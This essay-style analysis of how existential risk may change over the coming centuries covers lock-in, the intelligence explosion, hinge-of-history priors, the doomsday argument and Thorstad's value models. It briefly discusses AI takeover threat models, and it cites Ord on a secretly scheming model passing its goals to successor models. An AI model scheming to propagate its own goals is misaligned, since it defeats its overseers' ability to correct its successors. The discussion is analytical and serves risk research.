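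Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single authority at the top of the world order, such as a world government or a dominant AI system. Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, describes a version without a single ruler. States would sign treaties renouncing weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that all the parties had jointly built and inspected would enforce them. If every army depended on these systems, no government could order its own forces to break the treaties.

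Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it happens to reach a stable condition, and then to stay there. Suppose that in each century humanity has a 20% chance of reaching lasting safety and a 5% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise continues as before. The chance that it eventually reaches safety is then 80%, because safety is four times as likely as catastrophe in every century. After two centuries, though, there is only a 35% chance that it has reached safety, and a 56% chance that it has reached neither outcome. Someone can therefore be confident of eventual safety and still expect the 22nd century to be dangerous. AI matters to the timing because it might make the move to a stable condition much more likely in the next few decades.

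In Rethink Priorities' study of the hypothesis, David Bernard lists 18 premises that a strong version of the AI argument may need. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be 0.00038%. Bernard warns against taking this figure seriously, since the premises are related and some may be unnecessary. Several of the 18 concern ethics or the value of future lives, which don't affect how high the risk will be.

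The argument that aligned AI would make the world safe depends on five premises: the AI can deal with the other existential risks, it can prevent misaligned AI from causing a catastrophe, it stays aligned, no bad actor ever controls it, and no unforeseen danger defeats it. If each premise had an independent 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 24%.

Even that calculation is probably too pessimistic for the next two centuries. An AI system that could end the danger from pandemics could probably also stop many hostile AI systems, so the premises tend to be true or false together. The system would have to stay aligned for only two hundred years rather than forever. Even if one premise were false, some protection might remain.

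### One transition or many

A reader of Shulman's comment doubted that aligned AI could fend off misaligned systems 99.9% of the time, and thought the extinction risk from misaligned AI alone could be 1–5% per century. That compounds to about 2–10% over two centuries and, at the upper rate, to about 40% over a thousand years.

Shulman replied that a rogue system is dangerous now because it would have much room to grow. The solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every person alive, and almost none exist yet. Once aligned systems had taken up that room, a new rogue system would find few resources left and vast numbers of AI police looking for it.

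This is a good reason to expect the danger to fall, but only after aligned systems have spread that widely. The first aligned superhuman system might exist alongside rival companies' models and armies that don't trust it. The dangerous period would continue through that stage, however well the first system behaved.

Having a huge number of AI guards may also give less protection than expected. A trillion copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one might fool them all. Extra guards, like extra space settlements, help most when they fail independently. Using several very different models would reduce this problem, though each would have to be aligned separately.

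*The discount rate is not zero*, the essay Shulman was answering, argues that aligned AI could later become misaligned, so people would have to keep protecting it from theft and manipulation, much as they guard nuclear weapons. In the terms used earlier, a state risk would remain after the transition risk had passed.

People will presumably want to replace the first superhuman system with a better one, and each replacement might create another dangerous transition. Suppose the first replacement carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, because aligned systems help to check their successors. The total risk then stays below about 19%, however many replacements there are. If each replacement instead carries a 2% risk, the total risk over twenty replacements is about 33%.

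Relying on AI to build its successors could raise or lower the risk. Ord pointed out in July 2026 that a model secretly scheming while it designed the next one might pass on its own goals, so one misaligned model could corrupt a whole line of successors. An honest and capable model could also pass on its goals. The first few generations may therefore matter more than later ones. This supports the idea of a short perilous period, but it also means that one early mistake could ruin everything after it.

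Aligned AI would still have to deal with other dangers. Bernard notes that if defences against pathogens fall behind, AI might have to monitor people more closely than would be politically possible. Developers might also have to make their systems less capable to keep them aligned, which would make those systems less able to deal with the other dangers.

### What lock-in would preserve

A lock-in is an event after which values, institutions or a distribution of power last for a very long time. Human regimes usually change because rulers die and their supporters lose faith in them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. A digital institution would not age, and it could keep many copies of its goals and compare them to correct errors.

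If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that two or more would be corrupted at once would be about 0.03%. More copies would reduce it further. Keeping copies protects goals from accidental damage, but it can't show that the goals were good to begin with or that the system will interpret them sensibly in new circumstances.

Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* partly fills that gap, but nobody has ever built an institution of this kind, and the claim that one could last for millions of years is entirely theoretical. Lasting two centuries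 would be much easier. The Tokugawa shogunate ruled Japan for more than 250 years without AI, although it did not have to keep peace across the whole world.

A lock-in can lower later risk whether the regime is good or bad. Imagine 100 possible futures in which superhuman AI arrives in the 2030s. In 10 it kills everyone, in 15 a small group uses it to establish a permanent tyranny, and in 75 people end up safe and free. Extinction risk is 10% in the 2030s and close to zero afterwards. Existential risk is 25% in the 2030s and also close to zero afterwards in the futures that avoided catastrophe. Someone who looked only at extinction might count all 90 futures in which humanity survives as successes, even though one in six of them is a permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

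A tyranny of this kind may not require a mistake in alignment. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might abandon them. Replacing those people with obedient machines would remove that check. They think people could seize power with AI's help before AI could seize it alone, because a takeover is easier when powerful people help. A later, wiser system might be unable to undo this, since those who seized power would control it.

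Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests how such an arrangement might become permanent. If people settle other star systems, and each system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds a system at the start could keep it indefinitely. The initial distribution of power would then persist even without a world government.

Permanent stability can also do harm without a tyrant. Two countries might sign a treaty that their AI systems enforce forever, and both might come to regret it. A world constitution that had permanently fixed the laws of 1800 would have preserved slavery. A narrower lock-in, such as a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction, would carry less of this risk, but its enforcers would still need enough power to defeat anyone who broke it.

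It is also hard to say how bad a lasting regime must be to count as an existential catastrophe. Bernard notes that on the strong version of the hypothesis, rulers who never settled space could cause such a catastrophe without harming anybody, because they would give up most of the possible future. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive over the next two centuries might call the same outcome a success.

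MacAskill and Moorhouse think some protections against a bad lock-in are possible only before anyone knows who will gain most from AI. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. If this is right, people can't leave the whole problem to aligned AI, because the best time to agree on limits comes before it exists.

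### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also challenges measuring risk by calendar time. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless the world agreed to slow down.

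Their calculation starts with research effort. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, these trends could increase the number of AI workers 25-fold each year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or roughly 50% a decade.

Research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that achieving a century of progress in ten years would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that time. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, so it increases about ten-million-fold in a decade.

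That leaves a wide margin for things AI can't easily speed up, such as drug trials and slow physical experiments. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for these. The adjustment is a guess, and some fields might hardly speed up at all. But the average speedup could still be very high if areas like computer science and computational biology progressed fast enough.

To show the effects of rapid change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. The officer who talked a Soviet submarine captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo would have less than an hour to do it. Treaties, elections and human thought would not speed up to match, so people would have to make more decisions with less time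 for each. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher "for many years" during such a period, although new technology could also provide better defences.

If danger comes mainly from new inventions, the risk will depend on how far technology advances rather than how much time passes. Suppose that each century's worth of progress at the present pace carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The table shows the risk for four possible courses of technological progress.

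| Course of progress | Risk over the next 10 years | Risk over the next 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace throughout | 2% | 36% |
| Ten times faster for 10 years, then the present pace | 20% | 48% |
| Ten times faster for 30 years, then no new dangerous inventions | 20% | 49% |
| Ten times faster throughout | 20% | 99% |

The danger of each invention is the same in every row, and only the number and timing of inventions differ. In the third row, all the risk falls before about 2056. In the last row, the next 200 years bring as much progress as 2,000 years would at the present pace.

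The example leaves out two effects. First, people may handle inventions worse when they have less time, which would make each invention more dangerous. If this doubled the total hazard from a century's worth of progress, the risk in the accelerated decade would rise from 20% to 36%. Second, faster progress could shorten the time for which existing weapons pose a state risk, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

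A claim about "the next 200 years" combines views about how dangerous future inventions will be and when they will arrive. Two people might agree that a dangerous weapon is about a century of ordinary progress away. One would expect it around 2126, while the other, who thinks AI will speed up research, might expect it in the 2030s. Their forecasts for the 22nd century could be very different even if they agreed about how dangerous every technology would be.

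### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society profoundly but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, rather than in a single sudden transition. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow adoption further in hospitals and other places where errors could do serious harm.

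They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a capable model can do little damage if its owners limit what it may do and other people keep control of money, machines and weapons. They would rather strengthen society's defences in many places than rely on making every model safe. Mail filters, for example, can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

If they are right, AI is less likely to cause a peak in risk, but also less likely to remove the other dangers. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about 9% this century. If that rate continued and AI did not change it, the risk over two centuries would be about 17%. If instead a transition in 2038 carried a 10% risk, and aligned AI ended every other danger after a successful transition, the total over two centuries would be about 11%.

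Someone who considers AI very dangerous could thus expect a safer two centuries than someone who considers it harmless. This result depends heavily on the assumption that aligned AI would end all the other risks. It is also a poor reason to hurry AI development. If the other risks total 9% per century, a ten-year delay adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk, so waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger of the transition from 10% to 9%.

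Recent evidence makes it hard to defend the assumption that AI methods will advance slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in March 2025 that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and that it might reach a month of expert work in three to six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Public models now have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would have the same chance of completing tasks that take a working month in under a year from now.

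METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably explains most of the increase. An intelligence explosion requires this kind of feedback, but the feedback may not sustain itself. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance or efficiency of the software. They gave this roughly even odds.

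None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about adoption. AI has so far had little effect on GDP or employment, as Todd noted. But slow adoption protects less against some dangers than others. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI system, but a terrorist could use one the day it appeared, and AI companies use their own models immediately.

Ord's position falls between these views. In July 2026 he said that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, because research also requires choosing good questions and inventing new concepts, and progress may level off. He still considered an explosion a credible possibility. He also thought a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate who lacks practical experience, and could need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

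Ord's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of science, was 2038. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred. His essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, gives Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI as an example of someone with long timelines. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Before ChatGPT, an expert with long timelines might have seen no sign of AGI arriving within 30 years. Forethought's article on lock-in puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three.

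Ord argues that governments should prepare for the whole range of possible arrival dates for AGI, from next year to after 2040. He compares them to a town near a volcano, where experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or in more than ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it should start building barriers against the lava. For AI, this means preparing emergency measures in case AGI arrives early, while working on treaties and institutions that could take many years to establish.

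This uncertainty spreads the forecast risk over a long period even if the danger would be brief. If the transition carries a 10% risk whenever it comes, and its date follows Ord's distribution, about five percentage points of risk fall before 2038, about four fall between 2038 and 2126, and at least one either falls after 2126 or never arises. The average risk per year is about nine times higher before 2038 than between 2038 and 2126. But if 2038 passes without transformative AI, nearly all of the 10% risk would remain.

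## Arguments from our position in history

The case for a falling risk usually rests on claims about specifics such as pathogens, governments or AI, but some arguments use only humanity's place in time. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If people last that long, those alive now are among the very first. Some philosophers think this makes it unlikely that the present is the decisive moment in history, while others think it makes a long future unlikely.

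### What MacAskill means by influence

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time instead of invested. He wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for later generations to spend. At a real return of 5%, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so present opportunities would have to be exceptionally good to justify spending the money today.

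Influence depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the species but had no way of finding this out. That person lived at a pivotal time but had little influence.

A dangerous century may therefore offer little influence. Suppose one century carries a 20% risk of catastrophe that nobody can reduce, and another carries a 2% risk that a modest research programme could halve. The first is ten times as dangerous, but money does more good in the second. MacAskill himself says that a high risk nobody could lower would be of only historical interest to someone deciding what to do. Even if he is right that this is probably not the most influential time, this century could still be the most dangerous.

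He tests the claim that people alive today are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He acknowledges that this is bolder than Parfit's claim, which was about the next few centuries.

### His two arguments against the hinge

MacAskill's first argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, a rule for setting a prior (the probability a person gives a claim before looking at the evidence). People following the rule reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. A Scot who knows nothing else relevant would put their chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. Likewise, if a trillion trillion people are still to come, a person's prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one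 in 100 million.

People are often right to believe things that had tiny prior probabilities. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet anyone who sees the cards laid out should believe the order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should likewise suspect their reasoning. Present events are easier to notice than past or future ones, and people who want more action on extinction risk may be biased towards thinking the risk is high. He quotes Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin more than 2,200 years ago, who called the chance to unify China "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

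He then asks how strong the evidence would have to be. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A good medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI or pathogens could come close to that.

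His second argument is that influence has been rising and will probably keep rising. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, did not know that an asteroid could end humanity, and saw nothing wrong with slavery or torture. Such a person would have done better to leave money to people today than to try to improve the distant future directly.

MacAskill finds the comparison with 1920 or 1970 less clear-cut, but he thinks it supports the same conclusion. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and a few decades ago there was little anyone could do about risks from AI. People still know very little about how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse, or how to forecast more than a few years ahead. If later generations know more, they should be able to do more good with the same money.

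### The two counterarguments he grants

MacAskill considers two arguments on the other side fairly strong. The first is that everyone still lives on one planet. A single disaster could kill everyone, any sum of money is a larger share of total wealth than it would be in an interstellar civilisation, and a message can reach almost anyone at once. But like Thorstad, he thinks settling other planets would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence, and people may remain mostly on Earth for thousands of years. Living on one planet therefore doesn't make this century more influential than the next several.

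The second argument is that growth is unusually fast. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so rapid growth has to end. If a few inventions will decide the future, they are more likely to arrive when invention is fast. MacAskill calls this the best argument that the present is unusually influential. But it applies to any century of fast growth, and rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

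He concludes that humanity's most influential generation could well come in the next few millennia but is probably not the present one. This weakens Parfit's own claim about the next few centuries much less than it weakens the bolder one.

### Which prior to use

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit called the period decisive because humanity's survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will follow, so anyone who knew it to be true would know that humanity will survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

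Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. This allows a substantial chance that this century is the most influential. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that it is the first of a million. If it is the last, it is certain to be the most influential, because there are no others. If it is the first of a million, the chance is one in a million. The average, weighted by probability, is about 10%. It would be a mistake to divide one by the expected number of centuries, which is about 900,000, and conclude that the chance is one in 900,000.

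Almost all of that 10% comes from the possibility that humanity is about to end. Assuming a long future, the prior is still one in a million. Mogensen's correction therefore shows that a low prior can't rule out a high risk of extinction this century, but it gives no reason to think that people today live at the hinge of a very long history.

Ord had challenged the prior differently in the comments on MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the forum post that became the paper. MacAskill estimated that a million centuries remained and gave each the same chance of being the most influential. Ord replied that extinction or a lock-in can happen only once, and that if it happens early, nothing is left to decide in later centuries. Even at a constant hazard rate, such an event is therefore more likely to happen in an early century than a late one.

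Ord used Laplace's rule to quantify this. After 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event, the rule gives about a one in 2,000 chance of such an event in the next century. He preferred to count people instead of centuries, because he estimated that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. This raises the chance to about 5%.

An example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose humanity has 10,000 centuries left, and exactly one of them is the most influential. An even prior gives each century a 0.01% chance of being that one. A prior that favours early times might make a century's chance inversely proportional to its position, so that the tenth century is a tenth as likely as the first. The result then depends on where we start counting and whether we count centuries or people. The last column of the table shows the chances after updating on evidence with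 a Bayes factor of 100, roughly what MacAskill was willing to grant in 2019.

| Prior | Chance for this century before the evidence | Chance after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.01% | 1% |
| Favours early centuries, counting from the first *Homo sapiens* | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| Favours early people, counting from the first *Homo sapiens* | 1.4% | 58% |
| Favours early centuries, counting from today | 10% | 92% |

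The third row assumes that 100 billion people have lived so far and that each future century adds 10 billion. The last row is hard to defend, because there is no good reason to start counting in 2026. But in the middle rows, counting people instead of centuries changes the prior by a factor of about 50, which is enough to determine whether the same evidence leaves the claim improbable or makes it more likely than not.

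MacAskill agreed that the case for counting people was strong, but he rejected Ord's rule because it would give the first person who ever lived an even chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. If there were only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 75%, although one of them must be the most influential. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that make later ones impossible, or when the size of the future population is radically unknown. He also admitted that, when counting centuries, his rule gives the awkward result that a pivotal event had only a one in 2,001 chance of not having happened by now.

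By the end, the two men were closer to agreement. MacAskill accepted that people early in history may well have more influence, though he thought Ord's rule went too far. Ord said his main point was only that the prior should decline over time, and that he wasn't sure how to settle whether it declines fast enough to defeat MacAskill's argument. In the post, MacAskill had put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up".

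### Does influence keep rising?

One commenter on the 2019 post doubted that later money does more good, since the first money spent on a problem often achieves the most. Eradicating smallpox was far more cost-effective than the global health projects available now, and founding a field such as AI safety does more good per person than making it 1% larger. The commenter also thought MacAskill underestimated how much people in the past could have known. Alan Turing and other early computer scientists discussed the dangers of AI, and some people early in the 20th century feared engineered plagues.

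Mogensen finds the line between spending and investing unclear. Someone who pays for research to prevent extinction gives up money now for a benefit that may come much later, which is what people ordinarily call investing. The rise since 1600 in what direct spending can achieve may also be irrelevant to the choice MacAskill cares about, because it is no reason to save if saving has become more effective at the same rate.

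Mogensen adds that the argument depends mainly on people today having more influence than anyone before them. That would be an unusual position in history, so under MacAskill's rule the claim should have a low prior.

### Is it odder to be early or to be important?

Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that the surprising thing is how early people today are, not how influential they are. If humanity has a vast future, a random person would almost certainly not be among the first 100 billion. Once we accept that people today are that early, it is not much more surprising that they also live at an important time. If about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive now, being in the most important generation is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people.

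Shlegeris also shows that assuming every century is equally dangerous can lead to opposite conclusions about risk. MacAskill's 2019 post, as first published, gave humanity a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which would require a risk of about one in a billion per century. But someone who starts from present dangers, and thinks nuclear weapons alone pose a 0.1% risk per century, would give humanity only about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand centuries. Shlegeris prefers the second inference because there is more evidence about present risks than about the very distant future. MacAskill later revised the post, and Shlegeris accepts that this part of the criticism does not apply to the new version. It still applies to anyone who treats a hoped-for long future as evidence that the present is safe.

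If being so early is what needs explaining, one explanation is that the future is short.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a method for estimating how long things will last in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He extends Copernicus's finding that the Earth has no special place by assuming that the same is true of an observer's position in time. If the present is a random moment in humanity's total lifespan, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95%, in which case humanity's future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that is between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

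Under the same assumption, something that has lasted *p* years has a *t*/(*p* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. If humanity has lasted 200,000 years, its chance of ending is 100/200,100, or about 0.05%, in the next century and about 0.1% over the next two.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of the method. On the day his first paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were open on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. The formula was also correct for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders then in power, with one case still undecided. The limits are very wide, though, with the upper about 1,500 times the lower.

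These tests show that the formula works on average for a group of things of different ages. Carlton Caves's *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* argues that this average can't be applied to a particular case once its age is known, and that the prediction should then depend on how long things of that kind usually last. For example, Gott's rule gives a 14-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 28, although Gott puts the record for a dog at 29.4 years. Gott agrees that nobody should apply the formula to only the oldest or youngest dogs in a group, but an owner who knows a dog's age knows whether it is one of them.

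Bostrom makes a similar objection in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Terrorists who have loaded a truck with explosives and plan to destroy Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to estimate how long it will last. Estimating humanity's survival from its age likewise ignores nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI. Gott replies that nobody has data on the lifespans of other intelligent species, so a rule that assumes almost nothing may be the best available. That would be a good defence if people knew nothing else about the risks they face.

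The result also depends on the unit. Bostrom points out that the argument should count births instead of years, because the population has grown so much. He puts total births so far at about 60 billion. If the next century adds 10 billion, Gott's formula gives a 14% chance that humanity ends within that century, nearly 300 times the figure based on years. Both figures are calculated without any information about actual dangers.

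### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a more careful argument, which starts with a risk estimate based on evidence about actual dangers and then adjusts it. The reasoning is like guessing how many balls are in an urn that is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million. If someone draws number 7, the urn almost certainly holds ten, because drawing that number is 100,000 times more likely with ten balls than with a million.

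In the doomsday argument, people treat their place in the order of birth as a random draw from the places of everyone who will ever live. Bostrom's example compares a shorter future, in which 200 billion people will ever live, with a longer one, in which 200 trillion will. Suppose the evidence about asteroids, weapons and other risks makes the shorter future 5% likely. A person is 1,000 times more likely to draw a place around 60 billion in the shorter future than in the longer one, so the probability of the shorter future rises from 5% to about 98%.

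Even the shorter future in this example leaves 140 billion people still to be born, enough for 14 centuries at 10 billion each. But the argument can drastically raise the probability of earlier extinction. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that humanity ends in two centuries, after 80 billion births in all, and a 90% chance that 200 trillion people will ever live. The same reasoning raises the 10% to over 99%. Adding other possible futures between these extremes would lower that figure, but the argument would still shift probability from longer futures to shorter ones.

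Leslie did not think the argument proved that humanity would end soon. The argument shifts whatever probabilities a person already holds, and people can change those probabilities by making the world safer. He hoped it would persuade them to do so.

The main objection is that the argument leaves out a second adjustment. According to the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence for futures in which more people exist. In Bostrom's example, the longer future contains 1,000 times as many people, so this adjustment multiplies its odds relative to the shorter one by 1,000. The adjustment for birth order then divides those odds by 1,000, which returns the probability of the shorter future to 5%.

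MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, but it has the strange consequence that anyone who followed it would strongly favour any theory of physics on which the universe contains more people, before anyone had done an experiment. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails, but he looks for a different way to avoid its conclusion. This disagreement resembles the one over the anthropic shadow and has not been resolved. Until it is, a forecaster who multiplied a risk estimate many times over because of the doomsday argument would be relying on a very insecure premise.

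As MacAskill notes, the self-indication assumption only restores the probability of a long future. It does not show that the people at the start of that future have exceptional influence, so it is not enough to defend the claim that people today are at the hinge of history.

### MacAskill's change of mind

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said he had greatly changed his view. He had earlier argued from what forecasters call the outside view, which means assuming that broad historical trends will continue and being suspicious of claims that the present is special. Taking the inside view means examining how a particular process works. In early 2020, for example, someone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus infections seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change, even though it had been stable for decades.

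MacAskill had been informally comparing the two approaches since he wrote the original argument. He thought certain people who used the inside view had consistently been right about Covid, when vaccines would arrive, solar power and AI progress. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion.

He also gave a reason to think the next five to ten years are special. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so progress towards human-level AI should be unusually fast while that share is rising. This partly answers his earlier objection that rapid growth does not distinguish the present from later centuries.

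MacAskill's comparison was not a proper test, because he made it informally and predictions that came true are easier to remember. He said he wished he had done it more formally, and acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his new views. Todd's review later found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, which supports MacAskill on that subject. But all of MacAskill's examples concern events within a few years, and success with those is limited evidence about which century will matter most over millions of years.

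### What remains of the original argument

MacAskill's new view does not affect the distinction between influence and danger. It concerns how soon AI will transform the world, and a rapid transformation could leave people with a great deal of influence or very little. If AI companies race ahead and nobody can slow them down, the period might be extremely dangerous and offer most people hardly any chance to make it safer.

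His warning about bias also still applies. People in many periods have thought their own time was decisive, so anyone who reaches that conclusion has reason to check it carefully. But the numbers attached to the warning are now much less convincing. A prior of one in 100 million depends on assuming a vast future and giving everyone in it an equal chance, and reasonable alternatives are thousands of times higher. Some of the evidence has also improved. In 2019 the case for rapid AI progress was largely informal, whereas evaluators now measure how quickly AI systems are taking over research tasks. Those measurements are much better evidence of the speed of the change than of the chance of catastrophe or how long the danger would last.

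The argument from rising knowledge has changed the most. If AI produces a century of discoveries in a decade, people in the late 2030s may understand these problems far better than people do today. MacAskill's original reasoning would then favour saving some resources for ten years instead of two hundred. But the same decade could bring a lock-in or a catastrophe, after which better knowledge would be of little use because few important decisions would be left to make.

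## How the course of future risk changes the value of reducing it now

The value of reducing existential risk this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. Thorstad argues that, contrary to common sense, greater danger does not make reducing the risk more valuable if the danger never passes, because humanity would escape one catastrophe only to face the same odds again in the next century.

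### If the risk never falls

*High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model that Ord devised. Every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk, *r*. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. Multiplying each century's value by humanity's chance of surviving that far, and adding up the results, gives the expected value of the future:

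v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risk unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, a total of *v*/*r*. Multiplying *fr* by *v*/*r* gives *fv*, so the level of risk cancels out. Removing this century's risk completely is therefore worth only one century of human life, and halving it is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving the 20% risk is ten times more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is worth a tenth as much.

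Cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points does less good when risk is high. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05*v*, compared with 0.5*v* for a 2% risk.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people might live in them and live better. The table shows the value of a 10% proportional cut in this century's risk if every century has the same value, or if a century's value grows in proportion to its number, its number squared or its number cubed. Cubic growth could describe a civilisation settling space in every direction at a steady speed.

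| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear growth | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic growth | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises them far more when risk is low. Reducing risk in all centuries at once also adds little value. At 20% risk per century, a 90% cut in every century forever would be worth only 45*v*. Someone who argues that risk is high in order to persuade others to reduce it therefore weakens their own case, unless they also expect the risk to fall.

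### A perilous period that ends

Thorstad then adds a perilous period of *N* centuries, each with risk *r*, followed by a lower post-peril risk, *r*ₗ, in every century after that. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ · v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ

The first term covers the perilous period and is at most *v*. The second covers the safe future and is the product of the extra chance of surviving this century, *fr*, the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, and the value of everything after them.

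Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, and people cut this century's risk by a tenth. The first term is 0.04*v*. The second term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999*v*, or about 16*v*, which is 160 times the value of the same cut in the simple model. (The paper's main text gives 160*v* for this case, but its table and formula give 16*v*.) If the risk after the first two centuries is 1% per century instead of 0.1%, the cut is worth only 1.6*v*.

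| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Reducing risk now has enormous value only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. If the period lasts fifty centuries, even a later risk of 0.01% makes no visible difference to that value, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

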